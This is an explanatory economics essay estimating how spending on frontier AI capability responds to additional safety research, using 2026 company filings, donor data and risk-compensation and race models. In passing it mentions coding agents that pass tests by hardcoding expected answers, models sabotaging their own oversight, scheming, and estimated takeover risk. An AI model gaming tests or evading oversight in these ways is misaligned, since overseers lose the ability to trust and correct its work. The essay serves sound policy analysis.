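# How spending on frontier AI capability responds to additional safety work

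## What does it mean for capability spending to respond to safety work?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which write software, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. A handful of companies build them. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, lists the five largest as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. To build better models, each company buys or rents computing power ("compute"), hires researchers and gathers data. Capability spending (K) is what all frontier developers and their backers pay in a year for compute, staff and data in order to get more capable AI.

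AI safety research tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their makers did not intend. Its usable results include training methods that make models follow instructions more reliably, safeguards that block requests for help with weapons, tests for dangerous abilities, and findings about how models go wrong. We call these results safety output, S, and the yearly spending on them safety funding, F. Some of this money pays for teams at AI developers, and the rest goes to universities, nonprofits and government institutes.

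Safety work and capability work affect each other. Customers buy more of a model they can trust, while a test that finds a danger can delay a launch. More safety research could therefore raise capability spending, lower it, or leave it unchanged. Economists measure this kind of response as an elasticity, which here is the percentage change in capability spending that follows a one per cent change in safety work. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of this elasticity as a whole, but there is evidence of very uneven quality on its parts.

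### The elasticity and the dollar response

The elasticity of capability spending with respect to safety output is

ε = (dK/K) / (dS/S)

where dK and dS are small changes in K and S. If ε is 0.01, one per cent more safety output raises capability spending by a hundredth of one per cent. A negative ε means that safety work reduces capability spending. The change in K has to be an effect of the change in S, which is a stronger condition than the two growing together.

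A foundation or a government does not choose S, however. It chooses how much money to give, and money turns into results at some rate of its own. Write φ for the elasticity of safety output with respect to safety funding:

φ = (dS/S) / (dF/F)

If φ is 1, ten per cent more safety funding buys ten per cent more safety output. In the short run φ is probably lower, because experienced safety researchers are scarce and some of the new money goes to raising their pay. Safety output has no natural unit, so both φ and ε are hard to estimate.

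Chaining the two definitions gives dK/K = ε × φ × dF/F. Multiply both sides by K and divide by dF, and the result is the dollar response, m, the dollars of capability spending that one more dollar of safety funding adds or removes:

m = dK/dF = ε × φ × K/F

Suppose, using round numbers for easy arithmetic, that K is $500 billion and F is $500 million, so that K/F is 1,000, and that φ is 0.5 and ε is 0.01. A one per cent rise in safety funding costs $5 million. It raises safety output by 0.5 per cent and capability spending by 0.005 per cent, or $25 million. Each additional dollar of safety funding therefore raises capability spending by five dollars. If ε were −0.01, each additional dollar would lower capability spending by five dollars.

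With the same numbers, m reaches one dollar per dollar when ε is only 0.002. Nobody could see an effect of that size in the accounts. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI reported that its February projection of the large cloud companies' capital spending in the first quarter of 2026 was $155.1 billion, and the actual figure was $156.1 billion. Even this very good forecast missed by $1 billion in three months, forty times the $25 million in the example. Doubling all safety output, with ε constant at 0.01, would still raise K by only about 0.7 per cent. Failing to find any trace of safety research in total spending is therefore weak evidence that m is small.

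Whether the safety dollar was worth spending depends on how much harm the research prevents and how much the extra capability spending causes. Dollar amounts don't measure either of these, so a large m doesn't settle the question.

### How large capability spending is

The press most often cites capital spending by the big cloud companies, meaning what they pay for data centres, chips and other long-lived assets. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet spent $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, and could reach $740 billion for the year, according to the Financial Times count reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Epoch AI's measure was on trend to reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

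This measure is much too broad to stand in for K because it includes Amazon's warehouses as well as its data centres. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that some of the money pays for future capacity, such as leases and power contracts, or for the upkeep of existing systems. Much of the AI hardware also never trains a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half.

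The developers' own costs come closer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a fairly open account of its costs when it filed for an initial public offering in October 2026. Its operating expenses for the first half of 2026 were about $17 billion. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, lists $8.95 billion of this for computing and infrastructure, $3.15 billion for personnel and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. Only the research part belongs in K. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, calculated from the filing that serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of the compute bill and free users at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds, for training, research and Anthropic's internal use of Claude.

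Research compute includes more than the training of the model that is eventually sold. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that companies spend heavily on experiments at various scales before the final run. All of this spending counts towards K.

Anthropic's compute spending has grown since June. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. Higher prices explain part of the increase. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long contracts, according to the filing quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. If the fourth quarter matches the third and two thirds again goes to research, Anthropic's research compute for 2026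 comes to roughly $19 billion. This rough estimate is probably a little high, because the company bought the expensive short-term compute to meet customer demand.

OpenAI has published much less. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company's costs of all kinds totaled $34 billion in 2025, on revenue of $13 billion. For 2026, CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports an expected cash burn, or money out minus money in, of $45 billion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* gives projected revenue for the year as $36 billion, so total spending must be somewhere near $80 billion. In the same projections, compute and infrastructure make up a little over three quarters of spending between 2026 and 2030. The reported figures do not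 show how much of that is for research and how much is for answering the questions of several hundred million users.

These pieces give only a rough estimate of K. Anthropic and OpenAI might together account for $50–60 billion of research compute in 2026, if OpenAI's research share is between a half and two thirds. That figure excludes Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. A top-down calculation takes half of the $740 billion in cloud capital spending and assigns two thirds of that to research, which gives about $250 billion. Both calculations are consistent with a K of $100–250 billion in 2026, though this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

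Adding the cloud companies' figures to the developers' would count some spending twice, because the developers rent chips that the cloud companies buy. For example, Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for access to Nvidia processors. That sum would appear once as SpaceX's investment and again as Anthropic's rent.

Contracts of that kind also limit how fast K can respond to anything. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) puts the part due within twelve months at about $70 billion. According to Tom's Hardware's reading of the filing, Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. It can leave the SpaceXAI deal on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. A safety result published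 next spring could hardly change most of next year's spending, though it might change how Anthropic uses the compute or what it commits to for 2029. The elasticity is therefore probably much smaller over one year than over five.

### How large safety funding is

Safety funding is smaller and less well documented. The best current list of donors, the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), warns that many of its amounts are best guesses and that some money may be counted twice, as when one fund gives through another. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, had moved a total of $89 million towards reducing AI risk by the end of 2025 and $266 million by June 2026. The bulletin doubles that half-year's growth to estimate about $350 million for 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $130 million in grants. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, planned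 to give up to $100 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances, planned to give $20–40 million. The bulletin calls Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the biggest funder by far and says its giving is more than doubling in 2026. If Coefficient gives at least as much as Longview, philanthropic funding comes to about $1 billion in 2026.

Much of that money does not fund research, so not all of it counts as F. Coefficient also pays for training programmes, events, media and career advice, and the OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Research spending may be closer to half of the $1 billion, but this is a guess.

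Governments also fund safety work. Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023 with an initial £100 million, and several other countries run smaller bodies. Testing models for the government takes up much of these budgets, and whether to count it as research is a judgment call. A reasonable guess is that governments worldwide spend a few hundred million dollars a year on safety work.

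Developers' own spending on safety is the least known part of the total, and it could exceed the rest combined. The costs reported from Anthropic's filing don't separate safety researchers from other staff. If, for illustration, five per cent of Anthropic's staff costs and five per cent of its research compute went to safety, that would be about $1.3 billion in 2026, more than all the philanthropy just listed. At one per cent, it would be around $250 million. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests also makes it a better product, so even a company that wanted to publish an honest figure would have to decide what counts as safety spending.

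K/F depends heavily on these choices. Dividing $740 billion of cloud capital spending by $0.5–1 billion of philanthropic money gives a ratio between about 740 and 1,500, and the worked example's 1,000 is based on that comparison. On the definitions given here, with K at $100–250 billion and the developers' own safety teams included in F, the ratio could be between about 20 and 300. With φ at 0.5 and ε at 0.01, m is $0.50 at a ratio of 100 and $5 at a ratio of 1,000.

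The dollar response is the same whether or not F includes the in-house teams, as long as φ and K/F use the same definition of F. Suppose outside donors supply a tenth of all safety funding, and their dollars buy as much research as anyone else's. K divided by the donors' money alone is then ten times K divided by all safety funding. But a one per cent rise in the donors' money raises all safety funding by only a tenth of a per cent, so φ for their money is a tenth as large, and the product φ × K/F is unchanged. Multiplying the higher ratio by the φ for all safety funding would overstate the response tenfold. Similarly, an ε estimated for research spending will be too high for a K that includes warehouses.

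Dividing the growth rate of capability spending by that of safety funding does not measure the elasticity. Rapid progress in AI attracts both investors and worried donors, so the two totals would rise together even if neither affected the other. For example, cloud capital spending in the third quarter was 83 per cent above its level a year before, and the largest safety donor is more than doubling its giving. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an apparent elasticity of nearly 0.8, even though the growth in both could come from progress in AI.

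F may not stay small, either. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, starts from Nan Ransohoff's estimate of $370 billion in gross philanthropic assets and asks how much of it could reach AI safety in the strict sense over the next decade. Even one per cent of that sum, spread over ten years, would be $370 million a year. If F rose on that scale and K did not keep pace, K/F would fall, and each further safety dollar would move less capability spending.

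### Four things that "speeding up" can mean

The claim that safety work speeds up AI can mean several things, and ε measures some of them better than others.

The simplest response is higher total spending, as when a developer that would have spent $20 billion on capability over some period spends $21 billion instead. ε is meant to measure this response.

Earlier spending is easily mistaken for additional spending. A company may buy the same chips and train the same model, only sooner. When budgets grow as fast as they do now, small shifts in timing look big in yearly totals. At the cloud companies' recent growth rate, bringing every purchase forward by one week raises a year's spending by about 1.2 per cent, which is more than the 0.7 per cent from doubling all safety output in the example above. Delays have the opposite effect. Anthropic put off training a new model for more than a month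 to improve its security, as Hindustan Times (2026) reported from the filing. A delay like that can lower one year's K and raise the next year's by as much.

A company can also change how it divides its spending without changing the total. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it can move chips from serving customers to training, or from safety experiments to capability experiments. K as defined here rises in both cases, but an outsider who sees only the total will miss the increase.

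Finally, a developer can get more capability for each dollar. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while the underlying compute grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If a safety technique contributes to gains of this sort, AI advances faster while K stays the same and ε is zero. A small ε therefore would not show that safety research has no effect on the pace of AI. Cheaper capability may then raise spending, because people want more of it. Axios describes this pattern in the compute market, where unit costs are falling steeply but use is growing even faster, so total spending is rising. Showing that a safety technique raises spending in this way would need separate evidence.

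### The channels and how they add up

A channel is one causal route from safety output to capability spending. Six lead there directly:

- Crowding out: a developer that gets safety results from outside cuts its own safety budget and moves the money to capability.
- Risk compensation: better safeguards make a bold project look less dangerous, and the developer takes on more such projects.
- Demand unlocking: a safer model sells to customers, or for uses, that were closed to it before, and the prospect of revenue attracts investment.
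- Technique spillover: developers reuse a safety method to make models more capable or cheaper, which changes what a further dollar of capability spending will earn.
- Release conditions: a company or a government demands a certain standard of safety before anyone trains, uses or sells a model, and safety research can bring that day nearer or reveal that the model falls short.
- Regulation: safety findings persuade lawmakers to tighten the rules or reassure them enough to loosen them.

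Rivalry works on top of these. When one developer changes its spending for any of the six reasons, its competitors react, and it reacts to them in turn. Let ρ be the further change in spending that each dollar of change sets off in the next round. A first change of $1 leads to ρ dollars from rivals, then ρ² dollars in reply, and so on. As long as ρ is below 1 in size, the sum 1 + ρ + ρ² + … settles at 1/(1−ρ), the race multiplier. The whole elasticity is then

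ε = (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε₆) / (1−ρ)

with one term on top for each direct channel, positive or negative.

In an invented example, demand unlocking contributes 0.006, crowding out 0.001 and release conditions −0.002, while the other three channels contribute nothing. Defensible values are much harder to find. The direct effects here add up to 0.005. If rivals match half of any change, ρ is 0.5, the multiplier is 2 and ε is 0.01, the value in the worked example. If rivals pull back by half of whatever the first developer adds, ρ is −0.5 and ε drops to about 0.0033. At ρ = 0.9 the multiplier is 10, so a modest error in predicting how rivals behave, as race models try to do, can outweigh everything known about the direct channels. The multiplier cannot change the sign of the total, and if the direct effects cancel out, rivals have no change to match.

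This accounting formula gives a wrong answer if it counts the same dollar twice. Suppose a new safeguard satisfies a company's release condition, the company launches the model, and a bank that had been waiting for such a safeguard signs a contract. The investment that follows could be counted under release conditions or under demand unlocking, but not both. Using industry-wide evidence can also lead to double counting. If total spending rose by some amount after a safety advance, that amount already includes rivals' reactions, so multiplying it by 1/(1−ρ) counts them again.

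Crowding out affects F as well as K. If a foundation gives $1 million for safety research and a developer responds by cutting $400,000 from its own safety team, total safety funding rises by only $600,000. The $400,000 that the developer moves to capability belongs in the crowding-out term. An estimate should count the lost in-house safety work only once, either by lowering φ and entering the gift at $1 million, or by entering the gift at $600,000 and leaving φ unchanged.

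## When does better safety lead a developer to spend more on capability?

The same piece of safety work can lead to both crowding out and risk compensation. Suppose a university group publishes a reliable way to detect when a model is lying. A developer that was about to pay its own staff to invent one can now put that money into a bigger training run, which is crowding out. It may also spend more because it is less afraid of what that run would produce, which is risk compensation. Crowding out can add no more to capability spending than the developer would have spent on inventing its own method. The size of risk compensation depends on how much the fear of a disaster was holding the developer back.

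### Crowding out and its ceiling

Crowding out cannot add more to capability spending than the displaced work would have cost the developer. If a foundation pays $1 million for a study that the developer would have done itself for $800,000, the developer has $800,000 to move elsewhere. If it never intended to do the study, it saves nothing. The developer can also save more than the funder spends. If it pays its researchers three times as much as a university does, it might have spent $3 million on a study that a university could do for $1 million.

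The actual effect is usually well below the ceiling. If there was an even chance that the developer would have done the $800,000 study, it saves $400,000 on average. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes a lab that puts 50 per cent of its compute into capability research, 5 per cent into safety research and 45 per cent into serving customers. If the savings are split between capability and customers in the same ratio, about 53 per cent, or $210,000, goes to capability. The dollar response is then $0.21. With K/F at 100 and φ at 0.5, this adds about 0.004 to ε, compared with 0.02 for a response of a full dollar. The cost of the study and the even chance are invented, but no plausible values would make this effect very large.

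The amount of compute that outside safety work could free for capability is also limited. Anthropic reported that 6 per cent of its AI research compute went to safety in a sample week in July, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, though one week is thin evidence. If outsiders took over all of that work and Anthropic gave the freed compute to capability, capability's share would rise from 94 to 100 per cent, a one-time increase of about 6.4 per cent in capability research compute. Six per cent of the roughly $5.9 billion of compute that did not serve users in the first half of 2026 would be about $360 million.

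Freed cash may not affect capability spending at all. A developer that can raise as much money as it likes already spends on capability up to the point where another dollar isn't worth it, and a saving elsewhere doesn't move that point. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand, so a few hundred million dollars would hardly change Anthropic's plans. Chips and good researchers are scarcer. As Gan notes, Anthropic states in its filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. The company also told investors that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled people. Any crowding out there probably happens because the company moves chips and staff from one kind of work to the other.

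How much of developers' own safety work outsiders displace depends on the kind of work. Every developer wants its chatbot to stop insulting customers and would pay for that research itself. No company has a strong reason to pay for general theory about how very advanced systems might fail, because any company can use the results for free. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research because the costs come up front and the benefits spill over to others. Outside money spent on such research displaces little. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) examines which research companies are likely to do on their own. It suggests that universities may be well placed for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because this work does not always need the largest models and it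 produces publishable papers. Donors who fund research that developers would not do themselves get more safety output for their money and displace less of the developers' own work.

Outside research can raise a developer's safety spending. When somebody discovers a new way to make models misbehave, the developer has to reproduce it, then find and test a fix. That may take chips away from capability research, so this kind of outside work can reduce capability spending rather than increase it.

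### A small model of risk compensation

Risk compensation needs a model of what the developer wants. The one below is only an illustration and its numbers are not estimates. A single developer chooses its capability spending K and earns B·K^b if nothing goes wrong, where b lies between 0 and 1, so that each further dollar earns less than the one before. A disaster wipes out the earnings. The chance of avoiding one is exp(−hK/S), which falls as K grows and rises with safety output S, and h sets how dangerous capability spending is. With c as the cost of each unit of spending, the developer picks the K that maximises

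B·K^b·exp(−hK/S) − cK

When c = 0, danger is the only thing limiting the developer, and the best choice is K* = bS/h. Doubling S doubles K, so ε is 1. The developer converts all of the extra safety into extra capability, so the chance of avoiding disaster stays at exp(−b) no matter how much safety research there is. With b at 0.5, the chance of disaster is always 39 per cent.

In reality compute is very expensive, and a developer would stop spending at some point even if nothing could go wrong. Write x = hK/S for the danger that the developer accepts. At its best choice, the last unit of spending just pays for itself:

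B·K^(b−1)·exp(−x)·(b − x) = c

When S rises by 1 per cent, K rises by ε per cent and x changes by ε − 1 per cent. Taking logarithms of the condition and putting in those changes gives

ε = A/(A + 1 − b), where A = x(1 + 1/(b − x))

For b = 0.5 the results are as follows.

| Danger accepted, x | Chance of disaster | Capability spending, as a share of its level with no danger | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
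| 0.3 | 26% | 9% | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 52% | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 94% | 0.06 |

The third column comes from comparing the condition above with the same condition at x = 0. In the bottom row, fear of disaster holds back 6 per cent of the developer's spending, and ε is 0.06. For small dangers, this share and ε are nearly equal whatever the value of b, and they stay fairly close even in the upper rows, because safety research can only release spending that danger was holding back. An ε of 0.41 therefore requires a developer that spends about half of what it would spend if AI were harmless, and no frontier company looks much like that today.

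In the middle row, doubling safety output would cut the chance of disaster from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent if the developer did not react. But the developer responds by raising K by 28 per cent. The chance therefore falls only to 6.2 per cent, which means risk compensation removes a little over a quarter of the benefit.

All of this assumes that doubling safety output halves the danger of a given amount of spending. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes. If a doubling removed only a tenth of the danger, each ε in the table would shrink to about 15 per cent of its listed value.

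The economist Philip Trammell analyzes a similar model in *notes on risk compensation* (2024) and gets a less reassuring result. His developer pays nothing for capability, and its payoff if all goes well is C + k. Here C is the level of capability, measured by its benefit to the developer, and k is how much the developer's people prefer life without advanced AI to a catastrophe. With a survival chance of exp(−C/S), the developer chooses C = S − k, or no risky capability if S is below k.

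When k is 1 and S is 2, the developer picks C = 1 and has a 61 per cent chance of surviving. When S rises to 4, it picks C = 3, and the chance drops to 47 per cent. The extra safety work makes disaster more likely because a developer with something to lose besides its earnings takes no risk until the technology is safe enough to be worth it. Trammell compares this with flying, where there would be fewer crashes if aeroplanes were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, because nobody would use them.

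Flying did eventually become very safe, and the model allows for a similar outcome. Suppose the best available technology can't deliver more than C = 3. Once the developer reaches that limit, it can't respond to more safety work by raising C, so raising S from 4 to 8 lifts the survival probability from 47 to 69 per cent. Survival therefore first falls and then rises as safety work accumulates. Trammell guesses that in practice developers usually offset only part of the safety gain, partly because they take time to respond and the world is safer in the meantime. Economists have studied this effect in road safety for fifty years, and the evidence is mixed.

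The kind of safety work also matters. A developer has little reason to change its spending when research protects a model it was going to release anyway. Research that removes the danger from a much stronger model, which the developer had put aside out of fear, would raise K. Trammell does not conclude that donors should avoid funding safety work on stronger models, since companies are least likely to have done that work already.

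### How much danger does the developer count?

In the small model, h is the danger as the developer sees it, which may be far from the truth. Suppose the developer in the middle row has the same costs and earnings but believes the danger is only a third of its real size. It then spends 42 per cent more on capability, and the true chance of disaster rises from 9.5 to 13 per cent, but its ε falls from 0.41 to 0.23. A developer that underestimates the danger is more dangerous to begin with, but it offsets less of each safety improvement with extra capability spending, because concern about the danger was not limiting that spending much.

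There are good reasons to think that developers undercount the danger of moving faster. Each lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) builds a model of three labs around this problem. A catastrophe at one lab destroys what the other two have built, but the first lab has no reason to count their losses when it decides how fast to move. Even the combined losses of all three labs would leave out what the public stands to lose.

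Safety research can also change how much danger a developer perceives. In the small model, this perceived danger, h, and S matter only through their ratio, so a 1 per cent rise in h lowers K by as much as a 1 per cent rise in S increases it. A test that catches a model sabotaging its own oversight may alarm a developer more than last year's safeguards reassured it. Safety work produces both warnings and safeguards, so whether it raises or lowers capability spending through this channel depends on the mix.

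In the comments under Trammell's post, one reader argued that a lot of technical safety work is already frightening, or at least helps people agree on how large the risks are. Agreement matters because the most optimistic developer is the one most likely to proceed. Trammell welcomed the point and replied that worry about risk compensation could then be an argument for keeping safety work that way. Another reader thought that capability researchers and safety researchers want much the same things and mostly disagree about facts. Trammell doubted that their preferences are so alike, but if the second reader is right, evidence could change h quite a lot.

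False reassurance does the most damage. Suppose the danger is inversely proportional to S, but the developer believes it is inversely proportional to the square of S. The developer will treat 10 per cent more safety output as 21 per cent more. In the version of the small model without costs, it then raises K by 21 per cent, and the true danger rises by 10 per cent. A constant misjudgment, such as always believing that twice as much safety work exists as really does, makes the developer take more risk at every level of S, but in that version the risk doesn't grow as S grows.

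In 2024 Trammell thought developers weren't holding back much, and expected more restraint once AI became both more useful and more dangerous. There has been some since. Besides Anthropic's training delay, OpenAI held back a new model in September 2026 after it did poorly in safety evaluations, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Neither delay shows that the company cut its yearly spending. thezvi reads Anthropic's filing as a statement that the company will not slow down alone, and Anthropic calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models necessary to stay competitive in the filing.

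This evidence doesn't support a precise number, but I would be surprised if a developer held back more than a few per cent of its capability spending out of fear. If that is right, the rule of thumb from the table implies that risk compensation adds at most a few hundredths to ε. That can still be a lot of money. With the same K/F and φ as before, an ε of 0.02 is as much as crowding out could add if every outside dollar replaced a dollar of in-house work and all the money this freed went to capability.

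### How competition can use up a safety breakthrough

A developer is more tempted to turn safety into capability when there are several developers. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe described this in an August 2022 working paper, and Modeling Cooperation, a research group, built an interactive version of their safety-performance tradeoff model. It starts by supposing that researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it. The puzzle is why the systems that companies release a few years later are as risky as before.

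In the model, a company trades safety against performance, and a curve shows the highest performance it can reach at each level of safety. The breakthrough shifts the curve outwards. A company that keeps its performance the same gets a safer system, but it may lose to rivals that can now offer more performance at the old level of risk. Each company therefore moves along the new curve towards more performance, which can cancel the entire gain in safety.

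Better safety can't lead companies to spend more on capability when they are already at what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where further performance is prohibitively costly. A safety improvement then only makes their systems safer. Companies that care little about safety are the most likely to be at this boundary. Oddly, this means that small safety improvements help most when developers are reckless, while cautious developers may need a large improvement before total safety rises at all. Trammell's limit on C and the careless developer in the small model lead to the same conclusion through different reasoning.

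Total risk rises in some versions of the model, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice, because the safety improvement would have to work at every level of performance and the contest between companies would have to follow one particular mathematical form. Trammell's pessimistic example also assumes safety work that protects at every level of capability. Most real techniques don't protect that broadly. Researchers develop them on the models they have, and a method that works on this year's model may well fail on a much stronger one, so a developer that knows this has less reason to rush ahead. I therefore agree with Modeling Cooperation that total risk is unlikely to rise, though it remains quite possible that developers would spend somewhat more on capability.

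A published relative of the model makes it possible to ask how much extra spending would use up a breakthrough. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each developer divide its compute between safety and performance. Safety is

s = T·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

where X_s is the compute for safety, p is performance and T (the paper has a different letter) is the state of safety technology. The exponent θ measures the alignment tax, the extra cost of making a more capable system equally safe. Performance grows with its own compute raised to the power β. If T improves by 1 per cent and X_s stays the same, performance can rise by 1/θ per cent before safety is back at its old level. This takes 1/(θβ) per cent more performance compute. With β at 0.5, as in one of the paper's examples, the figure is 2 per cent for θ = 1 and 1 per cent for θ = 2. When θ is close to zero,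 safety hardly suffers from higher performance and no realistic amount of spending would use up the gain.

These figures describe a full offset, but a developer that has to pay for its compute will normally stop earlier. It may also take the extra risk without spending anything. Jensen and colleagues distinguish performance that comes from investment from performance that comes from how a company uses its existing system, such as letting a self-driving car operate in city streets as well as on highways. An AI company can likewise give its agents access to more accounts, or drop a check that slows them down. This makes the product more useful to customers and riskier for the world without changing K, so even proof that competition had led developers to cancel out a safety breakthrough would not show that ε is large.

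### Better safety technology or a larger safety budget

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers the same choice from the perspective of someone who wants a developer to be safer. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, models a developer as willing to give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Someone who wants more safety can either improve the technology, so that each sacrifice of usefulness yields more safety, or increase the safety budget, which is the amount of usefulness the developer is willing to give up.

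Better safety technology and a larger safety budget have very different effects on capability spending (K). Better technology lets a developer keep its risk the same while giving up less. Suppose safety measures slow all of a developer's research by 20 per cent, and a new technique cuts this to 10 per cent. Research then runs at 90 per cent of full speed instead of 80, which is 12.5 per cent faster for the same K. The developer may or may not decide to increase K as a result. A larger safety budget tends to reduce K. The developer may only pay for more safeguards, or it may go as far as not training a model whose risks it can't control.

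A developer with a large safety budget is, by definition, holding back, and the small model implies that its capability spending will respond more strongly to later safety research. Campaigners who persuade a company to be careful therefore make risk compensation a more serious issue there. That is hardly a reason not to persuade it, since the company would otherwise take the risk from the start.

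The model fits very well for what Redwood calls a "rushed reasonable developer", which shares the safety advocate's beliefs but has a dangerous competitor a year behind. Such a developer picks the measures that reduce risk most for their cost. If its returns to capability diminish, it will also spend more on safety as it becomes more powerful. Comparing safety budgets with capability budgets across companies can therefore mislead, because the capability may have caused the safety spending. The model also fits when a developer cares less about safety but lets concerned employees choose how to use a fixed allowance.

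Progress in safety research, as researchers judge it, has little effect on a developer's decisions when the pressure for safety comes from people with different beliefs. A company that wants to calm its staff will adopt whatever measures calm them. One that answers to outside risk assessors will work on what the assessors can defend to their own audience, and a law may require a specific safeguard that legislators picked years earlier. In each case, an excellent technique can go unused, and capability spending responds only if the research changes what these groups ask for.

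A rule that capped the yearly probability of an AI takeover would restore the connection between safety and capability spending, because developers would look for the cheapest way to stay under the cap. It would also produce the strongest risk compensation. If the cap limited spending, hK/S would be constant, K would rise in proportion to S, and ε would be 1. Redwood thinks such a rule is implausible. It expects companies to run takeover risks of roughly 10 or 20 per cent a year, and thinks a government that believed those figures would do something much more drastic than negotiate over the percentage.

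## Does safer AI sell better, and does the revenue raise capability spending?

Safety research can also raise capability spending by making AI easier to sell. This channel, demand unlocking, is a chain with three links: safety research makes products more reliable, reliable products bring in more revenue, and revenue, or the prospect of it, pays for more capability. With R for reliability and Y for revenue, the elasticity of the whole channel is

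(dR/R)/(dS/S) × (dY/Y)/(dR/R) × (dK/K)/(dY/Y)

If the three links have elasticities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, which are invented values, 10 per cent more safety output makes products 1 per cent more reliable, which raises revenue by 0.2 per cent and capability spending by 0.16 per cent. The channel's elasticity is therefore 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.016. With K/F at 100 and φ at 0.5, as before, an extra dollar of safety funding raises capability spending by 80 cents. If each link were half as strong, the elasticity would be 0.002 and the increase would be 10 cents.

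Y has to be the revenue of the whole industry. If a bank moves its contract from OpenAI to Anthropic because it thinks Claude is safer, Anthropic earns more, OpenAI earns less and Y stays the same. Reliability (R) also needs a fixed measure. A model that goes from doing 99 per cent of tasks properly to 99.5 per cent has raised its success rate by about half a per cent and halved its error rate. R can be based on either rate, as long as both links that contain R use the same one.

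### Can alignment pay for itself?

Nobody appears to have measured how much a given amount of safety research improves the products on sale, but some alignment researchers think the alignment tax can be negative, because a model that does what people want is a better product. Their standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Coding agents are another example. Programmers don't want an agent that passes their tests by writing the expected answers into the code, so research that stops this cheating improves the product directly.

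People who make this argument often see it as a strategy. Commercial pressure for more capable AI is very strong, so companies will drop safety measures that slow them down, but no one would have to persuade them to adopt a method that made models both safer and more useful.

One objection is that a method used for safety may improve a product for reasons unrelated to safety. An agent that thinks through the consequences of each action before acting is more competent, but checking whether the action would hurt somebody, as well as whether it would work, takes a little more computing. Customers also complain when models refuse requests, and some of those refusals are what safety training was meant to produce.

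The more serious objection is that much safety research has little to do with today's products. Work on scheming, where a model hides its aims from the people who train it, may matter enormously later without attracting customers now. The same is true of much interpretability research and of methods meant for systems that don't exist yet. A company that wanted revenue would do better to make its models cheaper or more capable. Those who think safer AI sells better reply that companies have already put far more work into cost and performance, so the easy gains there are gone, and that businesses buying agents to do office work care a great deal about whether the agents can be trusted. This reply seems right for work on the deception that agents already show, but much weaker for research on future systems.

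Even if the alignment tax were negative on average, that wouldn't show that safe AI is easier to build than dangerous AI. Alignment work could improve every product on the market, and the quickest way to build a very powerful system could still be unsafe.

The safety work that matters most here is the kind that helps sell AI products, and developers would pay for much of it themselves. Outside funding either replaces their spending or goes to research that does little to increase sales, so its effect on demand should be weaker than that of safety research as a whole.

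### Who gets the money from a safer model?

When a safer model saves its users money, the company that built it doesn't collect all of the saving. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much it does collect. In the model, one AI provider serves several businesses that compete with each other, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the cost. Events happen in this order:

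1. The provider decides how much data to collect for safety training.
2. Each business bargains with the provider over the fee.
3. Each business decides how much further safety training to do with its own data.
4. The businesses decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

Everyone looks ahead, so the provider chooses its safety training knowing how the bargaining will go.

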